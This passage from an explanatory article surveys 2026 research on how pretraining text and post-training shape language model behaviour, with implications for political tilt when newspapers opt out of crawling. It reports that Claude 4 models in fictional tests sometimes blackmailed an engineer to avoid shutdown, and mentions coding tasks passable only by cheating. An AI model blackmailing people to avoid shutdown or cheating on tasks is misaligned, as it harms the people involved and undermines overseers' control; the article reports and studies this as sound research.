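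Tice and colleagues say the main limits of their work are that the models are small, the test is multiple choice, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that leading companies now use for reasoning. They also trained each model only once.

### Larger models and conflicting examples

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, filled some of these gaps. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and roughly 340 million tokens of Tice's synthetic documents. They trained one copy of the model on the good examples, one on the bad, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through maths and coding problems, without any safety training that might have masked the effect.

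On Tice's own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. They did not keep that order on more realistic tests. In chat, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that text added earlier might have a longer-lasting effect.

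Both experiments complicate the idea that a model imitates whatever its corpus contains more of. Extra text about misbehaving AIs made OpenAI's finished model somewhat worse on questions close to that text, but on average no worse in the more realistic tests. The effect of propaganda might also fade outside its own subject, but the experiment on Chinese state news didn't test that, because all its questions were about China's leaders and institutions.

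A little post-training can also outweigh a lot of earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter under which an AI shares trading jobs fairly among crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. When fairness and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the fair one reduced that rate to 13%.

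When asked about the charter, both versions still knew it and endorsed it about equally. This is a warning for studies of political stance, most of which rely on questionnaires. Two models that give the same opinions could still behave differently when they summarise a speech or choose which news to mention. (The setting is artificial, and the researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once.)

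### Where post-training has gaps

Anthropic's work on its Claude models suggests that pretraining text matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. They argue that the model therefore drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

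The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues report that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning. This is a better result than OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted in much more depth than OpenAI's did, but no experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

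One explanation for these results is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attributes this idea to Marks and colleagues. If it's right, opt-outs would matter less than the volume of lost text suggests. A corpus that has lost half its newspapers still contains millions of articles in a careful, factual voice, enough for a model to learn that voice and for a developer to select it.

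Researchers disagree about which stage of training has the more lasting effect. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. But reinforcement learning can also make behaviour persist. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as honesty in realistic situations, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Its score on a broad test of misalignment worsened by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a version without the reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues add that large amounts of any kind of reinforcement learning may have a similar effect.

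The effects of opt-outs are least likely to show in a model's answers about well-known political controversies such as immigration, abortion and climate change, because post-training data covers these topics and developers check what their models say about them. That data probably contains few examples about a coalition dispute in Slovakia or a school board election in Ohio. Answers to such questions depend mostly on pretraining text, and a few newspapers that block crawlers may have written most of the careful coverage. Neither Ceron's statements about national policy nor a survey of American voters would detect a tilt in those answers.
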